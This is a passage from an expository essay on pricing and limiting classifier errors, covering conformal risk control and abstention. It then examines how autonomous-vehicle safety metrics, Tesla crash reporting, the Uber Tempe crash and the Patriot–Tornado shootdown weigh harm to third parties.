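Deliberately difficult tests can be informative without measuring the real error rate. In Kaur's example, an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time, so a single pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. About 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the tester has to know how often safe and unsafe systems fail the difficult test, and this information is often missing.

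### Every limit implies a price

The usual way to build a classifier around a limit is Neyman–Pearson classification, named after two statisticians who developed the theory for hypothesis tests. It minimizes one kind of error subject to a ceiling on the other. With a limit α on misses, the problem is to

minimize FPR subject to FNR ≤ α,

where FPR is the share of negatives that the system reports and FNR is the share of positives that it misses.

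Mathematicians solve such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ for going over the limit. Instead of treating the limit separately, they minimize

FPR + λ(FNR − α),

and choose λ so that the solution just meets the limit. At that point, λ is the exchange rate between the two errors. Tightening the limit by a tiny amount raises the false-positive rate by λ times that amount.

A system that uses prices instead minimizes (1 − π) × c_FP × FPR + π × c_FN × FNR, where π is the base rate. The two problems have the same solution when

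c_FN / c_FP = λ(1 − π) / π.

Any limit that constrains the system therefore implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, derive the same relationship for any number of classes and use it to turn limits into costs.

The formula includes the base rate, so a fixed limit on misses and a fixed weight on each miss stop giving the same threshold when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with the average positive three standard deviations above the average negative. A 5% limit on misses gives a false-positive rate of 8.8% and a λ of about 1.54. If 1% of cases are positive, the limit implies that a miss is as bad as 153 false alarms. The table shows the results for a million cases when the base rate changes and either the limit or the weight of 153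 stays fixed.

| Positives | Misses under limit | False alarms under limit | Price implied by limit | Misses under price | False alarms under price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 87,600 | 1,543 | 190 | 16,700 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 86,800 | 153 | 500 | 86,800 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 78,900 | 14 | 730 | 260,200 |

When positives become rarer, the system that gives each miss a fixed weight misses 19% of them instead of 5%. The limit prevents about 140 of those misses but adds roughly 500 false alarms for each one prevented. When positives become more common, the limit allows almost seven times as many misses as the fixed weight does. People who want a limit to protect potential victims may not expect it to protect those victims less than a fixed weight would when the danger is greatest.

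An engineer can apply a limit without knowing the base rate. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) sorted Chinese microblog posts about strikes into reports of real strikes and irrelevant posts. Censors delete many of the real reports, so the surviving posts give a misleading base rate. Five standard methods that minimized the total number of errors missed between 67% and 100% of the real reports. Versions that limited the miss rate to 20% missed between 15% and 20%. The standard methods treated both errors as equally bad, so the comparison doesn't show that a limit works better than a well-chosen weight on missed reports. The approach also assumes that the deleted reports resemble the surviving ones, which would be false if censors removed the most explicit reports first.

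### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps an average loss below a limit, whatever model produced the scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method. To limit misses, an engineer would take these steps:

1. Choose the limit α and collect n labelled positives that the model did not see in training.
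2. For each possible threshold, calculate the average loss R on those positives. The loss might be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, or the fraction of a tumour's pixels that the model missed.
3. Add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss of 1, which makes the average (nR + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Use the highest threshold at which this average is no more than α.

The proof assumes that the next real case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases, meaning that they could equally well have arrived in any order. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If the engineer could see all n + 1 in advance, they could choose the highest threshold that keeps the average loss within α. The imaginary case is at least as bad as the real one, so the threshold from step 4 is no higher than that. Lowering a threshold can't cause more misses, so the expected loss is no more than α. The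 proof fails for a loss that can rise as the threshold falls, such as the share of alarms that are false.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed and 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the share must have exceeded 10% in many of the divisions.

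This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. This guarantee is weaker than the one behind the 3/n rule and needs less data. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, conformal risk control needs only 999 positives, with the threshold set low enough to catch them all. But if many teams each did this with their own 999 positives, about 37% of them would get a detector that exceeded the limit. The other teams' detectors would miss few enough positives to bring the average down to 1 in 1,000.

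The guarantee doesn't protect any particular person either. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the 900 positives in one group and 41% of the 100 in another. Its overall miss rate is 5%, so it meets a 5% limit. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning about conformal methods in general. An engineer can calibrate each group separately, but then needs enough positives from every group.

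The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues set a 20% limit on the share of road objects a camera detector could miss. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Meeting the same limit in the four kinds of bad weather they tested produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

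A version of the guarantee for changed conditions adds a correction based on how far the new cases differ from the calibration cases, and this correction can be very large. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a study of software that screens DNA orders for hazards, held out whole biological families to imitate unfamiliar threats and measured differences of 0.19 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding even the smallest difference raises a 5% limit to 24%. Reweighting the calibration cases to resemble the new ones can help, but *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) cautions that this may not be enough if the relationship between images and correct labels has also changed.

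A standard measure of ranking may not reveal that false detections have exceeded the limit. When Patel and Jung counted frames as independent, some thresholds set in clear weather broke the limit in rain, even though the detector's uncertainty scores separated correct detections from false ones no worse than before.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Sometimes no single threshold can keep both error rates below their limits. A system can then be allowed to leave uncertain cases undecided and pass them to a person. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tried this on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When the classifier had to decide every case, keeping one error rate below 25% left the other well above 25%. With two thresholds, it left the cases between them undecided, and both error rates were typically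 below 25%.

These rates leave out the undecided cases. If a detector catches 80 of 100 positives, misses 5 and leaves 15 undecided, its miss rate among the positives it decided is 5 in 85, or 5.9%. If human reviewers then miss 3 of the 15, the whole system has missed 8%. Showing that the reviewers meet a strict limit takes as many positives as showing that a detector does. At a school that used a gun detector, human review did not prevent harm.

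In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested abstention on 15 datasets, including card fraud, mammograms and truck failures, and trained seven kinds of model on each. They used conformal prediction, which gives each case the set of labels that the model can't rule out. The system decides a case if its set contains exactly one label, and a person decides the rest.

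The standard version aims to include the correct label for 90% of all cases. Since only 1.7% of the trucks had the failure, a model could reach 90% without covering any of the failures. Some models covered 0.8% of them. Across all 15 datasets, the sets included the correct label for an average of 30.5% of rare cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised this to 92.2%.

A set that contains both labels covers a positive without catching it, because the case still goes to a person. The separate cut-offs left 38.3% of all cases to reviewers. A version designed to reduce costs covered 97.7% of the rare cases but left 71.9% of all cases to reviewers.

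It is unclear whether this saves money. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at 1, a miss at 10 and a review at 0.5, and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. They report an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for an ordinary cost-based threshold. But their summary table lists 0.340 for the threshold and 0.021 for the cost-reducing version, and the second figure seems to leave out the cost of reviews. Reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each would add 0.36, making abstention more expensive than the threshold. On the table's figures, abstention would save money only if a review cost less than about 0.44.

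### Should some harms never be traded?

The moral case for a limit is that some harms should not be traded for convenience. If a missed pedestrian is as bad as 153 needless stops, enough needless stops can outweigh any number of deaths. Someone who rejects this may think each person on the road has a claim to a certain level of protection, no matter how many other people are delayed. On this view, we owe a pedestrian at night the same protection as one at noon. If a camera can meet the limit at night only by raising 117 false alarms per image, the car should slow down, use another sensor or stay parked.

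Any limit above zero still involves a trade-off. Someone who allows one miss in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 has accepted the additional misses, usually because preventing them would require giving up too much. A limit of zero has the same problems as an infinite cost. A fixed limit can also make the trade-off inconsistent. In the worked example, under the same 5% limit, preventing one more miss would add 14 false alarms at one base rate and 1,543 at another. If these were two cities, relaxing the limit slightly in the second and tightening it in the first would save more people with no more false alarms in total.

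A defender of limits can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it settles the question. A rule that every defendant must have a lawyer also implies a price for each wrongful conviction it prevents, but most people would defend the rule by saying that defendants have a right to a lawyer, not by citing that price. The comparison is fair only if the limit protects each person, and a limit on an average doesn't. An overall miss rate of 5% does little to protect someone in the group with a 41% miss rate. The argument from individual claims therefore supports separate limits for groups and conditions, which are much harder to verify than a single overall limit.

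A limit alone also gives no reason to avoid the misses it allows. Neyman–Pearson classification raises the threshold until misses reach the limit, even if the detector could have avoided most of them with very few extra false alarms. Penalizing every miss as well as setting a limit solves this problem. In Tian and Feng's formula, the weight on a class's errors, before adjusting for the base rate, is w + λ, where w is an ordinary penalty and λ is an additional penalty that is zero unless the limit would otherwise be broken. Taylor and colleagues plan a similar combination for their road detector, in which the user chooses how many false alarms to accept per avoided miss and a limit on misses overrides that choice when necessary.

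## What is lost when harm is scored from the machine's own position?

Weighting errors and limiting them both require a measure of harm, and the easiest measures to collect come from the machine and its operator. A car's sensors record its deceleration, its software records changes of route, and the company's accounts record fines and repairs. Egocentric scoring judges an error by its effect on the system, its plan or its operator. It tends to leave out third parties, the people who suffer from an error but don't own, operate or use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of somebody else's car.

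A car can only hit people within its reach, so any estimate of who is in danger has to use the car's position and speed. Lyssenko and colleagues' criticality score does this, but it measures the danger to the pedestrian. The mistake is to also use the effect on the machine to decide how bad the harm is.

### The car's body

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 mph. Its airbags did not deploy, and the operator behind the wheel was unhurt.

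The physics explains why. Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg person at that speed and carries the person along. Momentum is conserved, so both end up moving at

2,000 × 17.4 / (2,000 + 75) = 16.8 metres per second.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, changing the person's speed by nearly 17 metres per second and its own by about 0.6. Hard braking slows a car by that much in less than a tenth of a second. If the same car hit an identical parked car at the same speed, its speed would change by 8.7 metres per second. Measured by the jolt to the car, hitting an empty parked car is therefore about 14 times as bad as hitting a person. If the car were twice as heavy, hitting the pedestrian would jolt it only half as much, but the pedestrian would be no better off.

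An airbag protects the people inside a car, so it makes sense for the car's own deceleration to trigger it. But a count of serious crashes based on the same trigger can miss those that hurt people outside the car.

Tesla's published crash rates depend largely on such triggers. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and found that Tesla receives data mostly on crashes with a "pyrotechnic deployment", in which an explosive charge fires a safety device (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had never reported to the company.

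The definition can include pedestrian strikes, because the devices listed in a footnote include a hood feature that softens the impact for a pedestrian, as well as airbags and seat-belt tighteners. A strike that doesn't set off the airbags can still be counted if the car has this feature and it fires. But NHTSA gives no figure for how often that happens, or for how many pedestrian strikes set off no device. In one of its examples, a Tesla traveling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA doesn't say whether any device fired.

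Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, grades collisions in a similar way. It gives airbag deployments as examples of high-severity collisions, and cases where the airbags nearly deployed as examples of low-severity ones. Cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla also tests how its cars behave around pedestrians, and reports that the system passed 99.7% of its crosswalk tests in European cities, but it grades the severity of a collision by what happened inside the car.

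Such a count could improve while pedestrians became less safe. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes with other vehicles that set off an airbag and 10 pedestrian strikes, 2 of which set off any device. Over the same distance, an automated fleet has 50 such crashes and 20 pedestrian strikes, 4 of which set off a device. The count falls from 102 to 54, a drop of 47%, although twice as many pedestrians are hit. Nobody has shown that this is happening with Tesla's system, but the count couldn't rule it out.

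Critics have focused instead on Tesla's US average, which counts crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman (2025) objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this includes crashes with no airbag deployment, which Tesla largely leaves out of its own figures, so the comparison favors Tesla. Two US senators make the same objection in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) and point out that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments.

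That would be a fairer comparison, but it would still be egocentric, because airbag deployment and towing both depend on the state of the vehicle. A car that has killed a pedestrian may have only a dented hood and still be drivable. Tesla does say that federal records of fatal crashes include some "non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". It doesn't name the types, though pedestrians and cyclists would fit the description.

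Counts like these can also miss the most severe crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the car was so badly damaged.

The federal reporting rule for driver-assistance crashes uses a better trigger. According to *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (Anderson, 2026), manufacturers must report a crash if it involved an airbag deployment, a tow-away, an injury, a death, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. A crash that strikes a pedestrian or cyclist therefore counts regardless of what happened to the car. However, as Senator Markey's office points out in its letter, manufacturers don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Tesla's figures include mileage but not a reliable count of pedestrian strikes, so the public can't calculate how often the system hits pedestrians per mile from either source.

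### The car's plan

Standard scores for object detectors count a missed car far down the road as just as bad as a missed car braking directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging a mistake by how much it changes the driving. Their method runs a planner, the software that decides where the car should go, twice on the same scene. One run uses the correct objects and the other uses the objects that the detector reported. Each run gives probabilities for the car's position at a series of moments over the next four seconds. If P is the distribution from the correct objects and Q the one from the detector's, the score at each moment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

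Σ P log (P / Q),

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Adding up the moments gives the planning KL-divergence, or PKL.

Philion and colleagues trained the planner on about 1.2 million recorded car trajectories. PKL penalized missed vehicles more heavily when they were close or fast, though it wasn't explicitly designed to, while the standard score treated them almost the same as distant or slow ones. The scene that PKL scored worst contained a phantom object directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict that the car would stop.

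They also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in a scene was more dangerous, using 75 scenes on which PKL and the standard score disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. This is good evidence that the standard score leaves out things people care about. It is weaker evidence about harm to people outside the car, because the survey called the car "Herbie" to encourage workers to empathize with it. Some workers' comments also suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

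A related measure, the support distance error, uses the car's path without running a planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses it because a detected box can overlap an object almost perfectly and still stick out into the car's lane. One line is drawn through the car in the direction it is heading, and another at right angles to it. For each line, the measure compares its distance to the nearest edge of the real object with its distance to the nearest edge of the detected one. The error is the larger of the two differences.

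To test it, they looked for collisions between recorded objects and an enlarged outline of the car. The average error was 11 cm where both the real object and the detected box showed a collision, and 16 cm where only one did. The overlap between box and object, which is the usual measure, was about 90% in both cases and so did not distinguish them.

Both measures have a reasonable defence. Human drivers brake for pedestrians, so a planner trained on their driving should brake too. Missing a pedestrian then changes the plan a great deal and gets a bad score. The metric therefore reflects the importance of avoiding pedestrians without requiring an engineer to put a number on a death. The planner can also account for context that a fixed table of penalties would miss, such as whether the car is moving towards the pedestrian or waiting at a light.

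But the metric scores an error by how much it changes the planner's plan, so it can give a harm only as much weight as the planner does. The table applies the PKL formula to three simplified planners that either stop or continue, and shows the penalty for missing a person who is there and for reporting one who isn't.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping if it detects a person | 90% | 99% | 1% |
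| Chance of stopping if it detects nobody | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Penalty for a miss | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Penalty for a false alarm | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0 |

Planner C ignores people, so any detector gets a perfect score with it, including one that never detects anybody. Planners A and B both stop for people, but a miss is penalized 1.7 times as heavily as a false alarm with A, and the ratio is reversed with B. The difference comes entirely from each planner's confidence in its own behaviour, not from what happens to the pedestrian. An engineer who chose the detector's threshold to minimize the expected penalty would set it at 37% with planner A and 63% with planner B. At either threshold, the system would ignore a one-in-three chance that a person was in the road.

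The planner that Philion and colleagues used may not distinguish people from things. Its input has three layers for the map and five for detected objects, one for each of five moments. All the objects at a given moment share a layer, apparently without labels for what they are, so a person and a traffic barrier of the same size in the same place would be identical in the input, and missing either would get the same penalty. Support distance error has the same limitation, since a 16 cm error counts equally at the edge of a wall or a child.

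Philion and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. PKL gave its best score to a scene where the car was waiting at a light and the detector reported several people who weren't there. They note that detecting people on the sidewalk may matter a great deal for other uses, such as an automated taxi, and they don't recommend using PKL alone.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that PKL depends on one particular planner. They estimate the costs that a driver seems to be minimizing, and give an error more weight the more it would change those costs. In a demonstration, they applied the method to a simulated vehicle whose designers had set the reward for reaching its goal at four times the penalty for a collision. The estimated weights were 1.21 for the goal and about 0.36 for collisions, which the paper describes as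 almost exactly the original ratio. The two weights apply to different quantities, so they don't show that the vehicle would trade four collisions for one arrival. But a metric built this way would include the designers' preference for arriving in its definition of a serious error.

Planner-based scores are also not clearly better at predicting crashes. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car, driving 36 routes with each. They measured how closely various scores correlated with the number of collisions.

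| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, giving nearby objects more weight | 0.96 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average difference between the two planned routes | 0.77 |
| Difference between the end points of the two routes | 0.65 |

The planner-based scores here measure the distance between planned routes, so this is not a direct test of PKL. Sixteen detectors and one planner are also a small sample. Still, the best predictor was egocentric only in the harmless sense, since it used the car's position only to decide which objects mattered. The number of collisions is a crude standard, because hitting a pedestrian counts the same as hitting a truck.

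### The operator's accounts

A company can also score errors by what they cost the company. Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that reads traffic signs from a distance, when the image is still small and noisy. The car accepts the reading with the lowest risk rather than the most probable one. Risk is measured by conditional value at risk, the same average over the worst outcomes that Corso and colleagues used for aircraft. The costs, in thousands of euros, combine estimates for traffic-sign violations, such as potential fines and vehicle damage. They do not mention injury to other people among these costs.

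The method would work with any table of costs, and Liu and colleagues say the user should supply them. Fines and damages also make the operator pay for some of the harm to other people. If a company had to pay in full for every injury it caused, minimizing its own costs would mean taking everyone's injuries into account.

In practice, these payments are an unreliable substitute. The fine for running a stop sign doesn't normally depend on whether somebody was about to cross, and the operator pays it only if caught. Suppose running a particular stop sign does 1,000 euros of harm to others on average, and the police catch one violation in 50. The fine would have to be 50,000 euros for the operator's expected cost to match the harm.

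Elkan's card fraud example has the same gap. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 20 dollars in customer annoyance, but the customer may be stranded abroad without money for a hotel. The customer can at least switch banks, while a pedestrian has no such option with a car company, so a score based on the company's revenue will reflect the pedestrian's interests even less.

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), they argue that many definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's goal for granted. Under such a definition, an employer that wants only profit treats applicants fairly if it treats equally profitable ones alike. They propose working backwards from an algorithm's decisions to the weight it implicitly gives each person's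 welfare.

We can work backwards from a decision threshold to the cost ratio it implies. Suppose a needless stop costs a taxi company 1 euro in lost time, and the company's cars brake only when the probability of a pedestrian is above 1%. The company is acting as though hitting a pedestrian cost 99 euros. It may never have considered that figure, and its managers would presumably reject it. A needless stop can also injure somebody, which would justify a higher threshold, but then the company should be able to say how often that happens. This calculation gives regulators and the public a specific figure to dispute, even if the company insists that it has never put a price on a life.

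### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004 as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed the soldiers such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

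The inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The soldiers' training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

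The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the soldiers had incomplete information about the aircraft around them.

A cost matrix shows how the decision to fire depends on whose deaths count. Suppose a real missile would have killed four soldiers and firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two airmen. If all six lives count equally, the soldiers should fire when the chance of a real missile is above 2 / (2 + 4), or about 33%. If only the battery's own losses count, the deaths from a false alarm are ignored and that threshold falls to zero. The soldiers should fire at anything that has any chance of being a missile, just as an airport that ignores the harm of a search should search everybody.

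However, a low threshold can also be justified by the danger to others. The Patriot was there to protect other people from ballistic missiles, and losing its radar could have left them exposed. If the loss would have led to another 94 deaths on average, the threshold would be 2 / (2 + 98), or 2%, with every life counted equally. This argument depends on the real danger to those people, and it still requires a realistic probability that the object is a missile.

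The soldiers believed that a missile was about to hit them, and most of the inquiry's findings concern why they believed it, so the shooting wasn't simply a case of them valuing themselves above two airmen. The egocentric scoring came from the rules. The category "anti-radiation missile" meant a danger to the battery, and the right of self-defence permitted the crew to fire in response. The inquiry judged the rules of engagement not robust enough to stop the system from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew from shooting it down. The airmen were third parties to the battery's decision and depended on safeguards outside it, such as identification codes and a connection to other units. When these failed, almost all the remaining information concerned the danger to the battery.

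### Scoring the injury instead

The obvious remedy is to score a miss by the injury it could cause to whoever gets hit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) does this because safety affects other road users as well as the people in the car. Its metric identifies missed objects that could collide with the car, estimates the speed of each impact, and multiplies the detector's score by a factor that depends on the speed and on whether a vehicle's crumple zone protects the victim. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 if death is likely.

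In one real street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported nothing that wasn't there, so its precision was 100%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist in the car's potential path, so its safety score was zero. That score is closer to most people's judgment than the 100% precision is. But a score of zero, like an infinite penalty, can't get any worse. The metric uses only the worst miss in each frame, so missing five cyclists would score no worse than missing one.

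A later metric from the same research group uses a continuous scale. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each object a weight equal to its criticality, roughly how likely it is that missing it would lead to a collision, multiplied by the severity of that collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a model of real accidents. If V is the car's speed in km/h and A is the pedestrian's age, the probability of death is

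1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A)).

At 39 mph (about 63 km/h), this gives 14% for a 30-year-old and 70% for an 80-year-old, regardless of the size of the jolt to the car.

Much of this information disappears when the metric converts probabilities into severities between 0 and 1. If death is less likely than not, the metric uses the probability of serious injury instead. The 30-year-old then gets a severity of about 0.76 and the 80-year-old about 0.88, although the older person is nearly five times as likely to die. At 25 mph, the 30-year-old has a 49% chance of serious injury in the same accident model. Gamerdinger and colleagues treat any chance below 50% as a prediction of no harm to the pedestrian, and give this case a severity of 0.39. A metric for grave but uncertain harms should instead multiply even a modest probability by a large weight.

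Using age is also a moral choice. Older people get more weight here because they are more likely to die from the same impact. A designer who counted the years of life lost might give them less weight. A pedestrian's age can only be estimated from a camera image, so a simpler rule would use the average risk for all pedestrians at a given speed.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this metric on 159 simulated collisions between two vehicles, with artificial sensor errors, so their tests don't show how well it works for pedestrians. In one example, a detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the two cars got closer, the safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while a standard score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The metric responds to danger as its designers intended, but nobody has yet checked whether vehicles injure fewer people when their detectors score well on it.

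Multiplying criticality by severity also makes the weight depend on getting criticality right. If the metric wrongly gives a pedestrian a criticality of zero, the weight is zero however deadly the impact would be. Many existing measures of criticality were designed for encounters between vehicles, which can't turn as suddenly as people can. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for pedestrians and cyclists. It maps the area a person could reach at a fast walk, in any direction but with some preference for straight ahead, and the area the car could reach in the same time. The person is critical if the two areas overlap, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

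The table compares it with three older measures on the pedestrians in a large set of simulated drives.

| Measure | Critical pedestrians identified | Flagged pedestrians who were critical |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3% | 99% |
| Time to accident | 97% | 9% |
| RSS safety distances | 28% | 61% |
| New measure | 45% | 96% |

The new measure clearly improves on time to collision and the safety distances from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. But it still misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled as critical, which would be a serious failing in a test of whether a car is safe. Time to accident misses very few, but it flags so many people that it hardly separates those in danger from everybody else.

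The labels are uncertain too. They came from formulas, one of which combines older criticality measures, so the table measures agreement with other rules rather than with real accidents. The same team trained a model to predict the labels for all road users and got much better agreement, but it chose the model's threshold on the test data. The model also uses positions and speeds like those that determined the labels, so it may largely have relearned the labelling rules. Neither the new measure nor the model includes severity, so a pedestrian and a truck that are both critical count the same.

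A more basic gap in these severity-based metrics is that they account only for the victims of misses. EPSM's object score has no penalty for reporting something that isn't there, so a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would miss nobody and get a perfect score. Volk and colleagues do count false alarms, but they penalize them equally whether the car stops in an empty street or on a motorway with a truck close behind. The truck driver is also a third party, as are the passengers of any car that swerves to avoid a collision. To account for them, a metric would have to estimate the severity of crashes caused by needless braking, using the same injury scale it applies to a missed pedestrian.

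## What did two pedestrian crashes show about the price of false alarms?

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, from about 350 feet away. It never braked hard, partly because its designers wanted to avoid needless emergency stops. In 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The published investigations of the two crashes don't mention a cost matrix. But both companies had rules for what a car should do in an emergency, and such rules implicitly give some weight to a false alarm, even if nobody has calculated it.

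### How labels affected the Uber car's predictions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, the software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as static and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

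Herzberg was walking across the road, pushing a bicycle. The software never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
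| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history, so it couldn't detect that she was moving. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

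The rule for "other" presumably spared passengers some braking for harmless objects, but it also meant that the software did not treat an unidentified person walking towards the car's lane as a hazard until she reached it. Uber had also not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although it might predict a crossing from the movement of somebody it consistently labelled as a pedestrian. In effect, the designers had set the base rate of jaywalking close to zero. They had reason to know better, since Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

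A lower detection threshold would not have helped, because the car had already detected her. A heavier training weight on missed pedestrians might have produced the right label sooner, but that would have helped only if the label had then stayed the same. The moral weight of an error depends on everything the system does with a label, and a cost matrix for the classifier alone would not have accounted for the deleted history.

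### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow by more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or required braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

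Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The worry was legitimate, because a false alarm can hurt third parties, such as a driver following too closely. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of them.

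The price that Uber put on false alarms depends on how reliable the operator was. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real and q the probability that the operator would deal with it in time. Holding back the brakes is cheaper than applying them only if

p × (1 − q) × c_FN < (1 − p) × c_FP.

Suppose p, the probability that the pedestrian is real, is 90%, and failing to brake for a real pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing. Suppression then makes sense only if the operator fails less than about once in 9,000 emergencies. If the operator fails once in 20, it makes sense only if a miss is little more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The formula leaves out the value of checking again, which might show that nobody was there. But during the one second of suppression, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres.

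If braking within the two limits could still prevent the crash, Uber's car would then brake up to those limits. If it couldn't, the car would brake less, slowing gradually and sounding an alert. The designers had in effect distinguished only between collision and no collision, treating hitting somebody at 20 mph as just as bad as hitting them at 40.

### What immediate braking could have done

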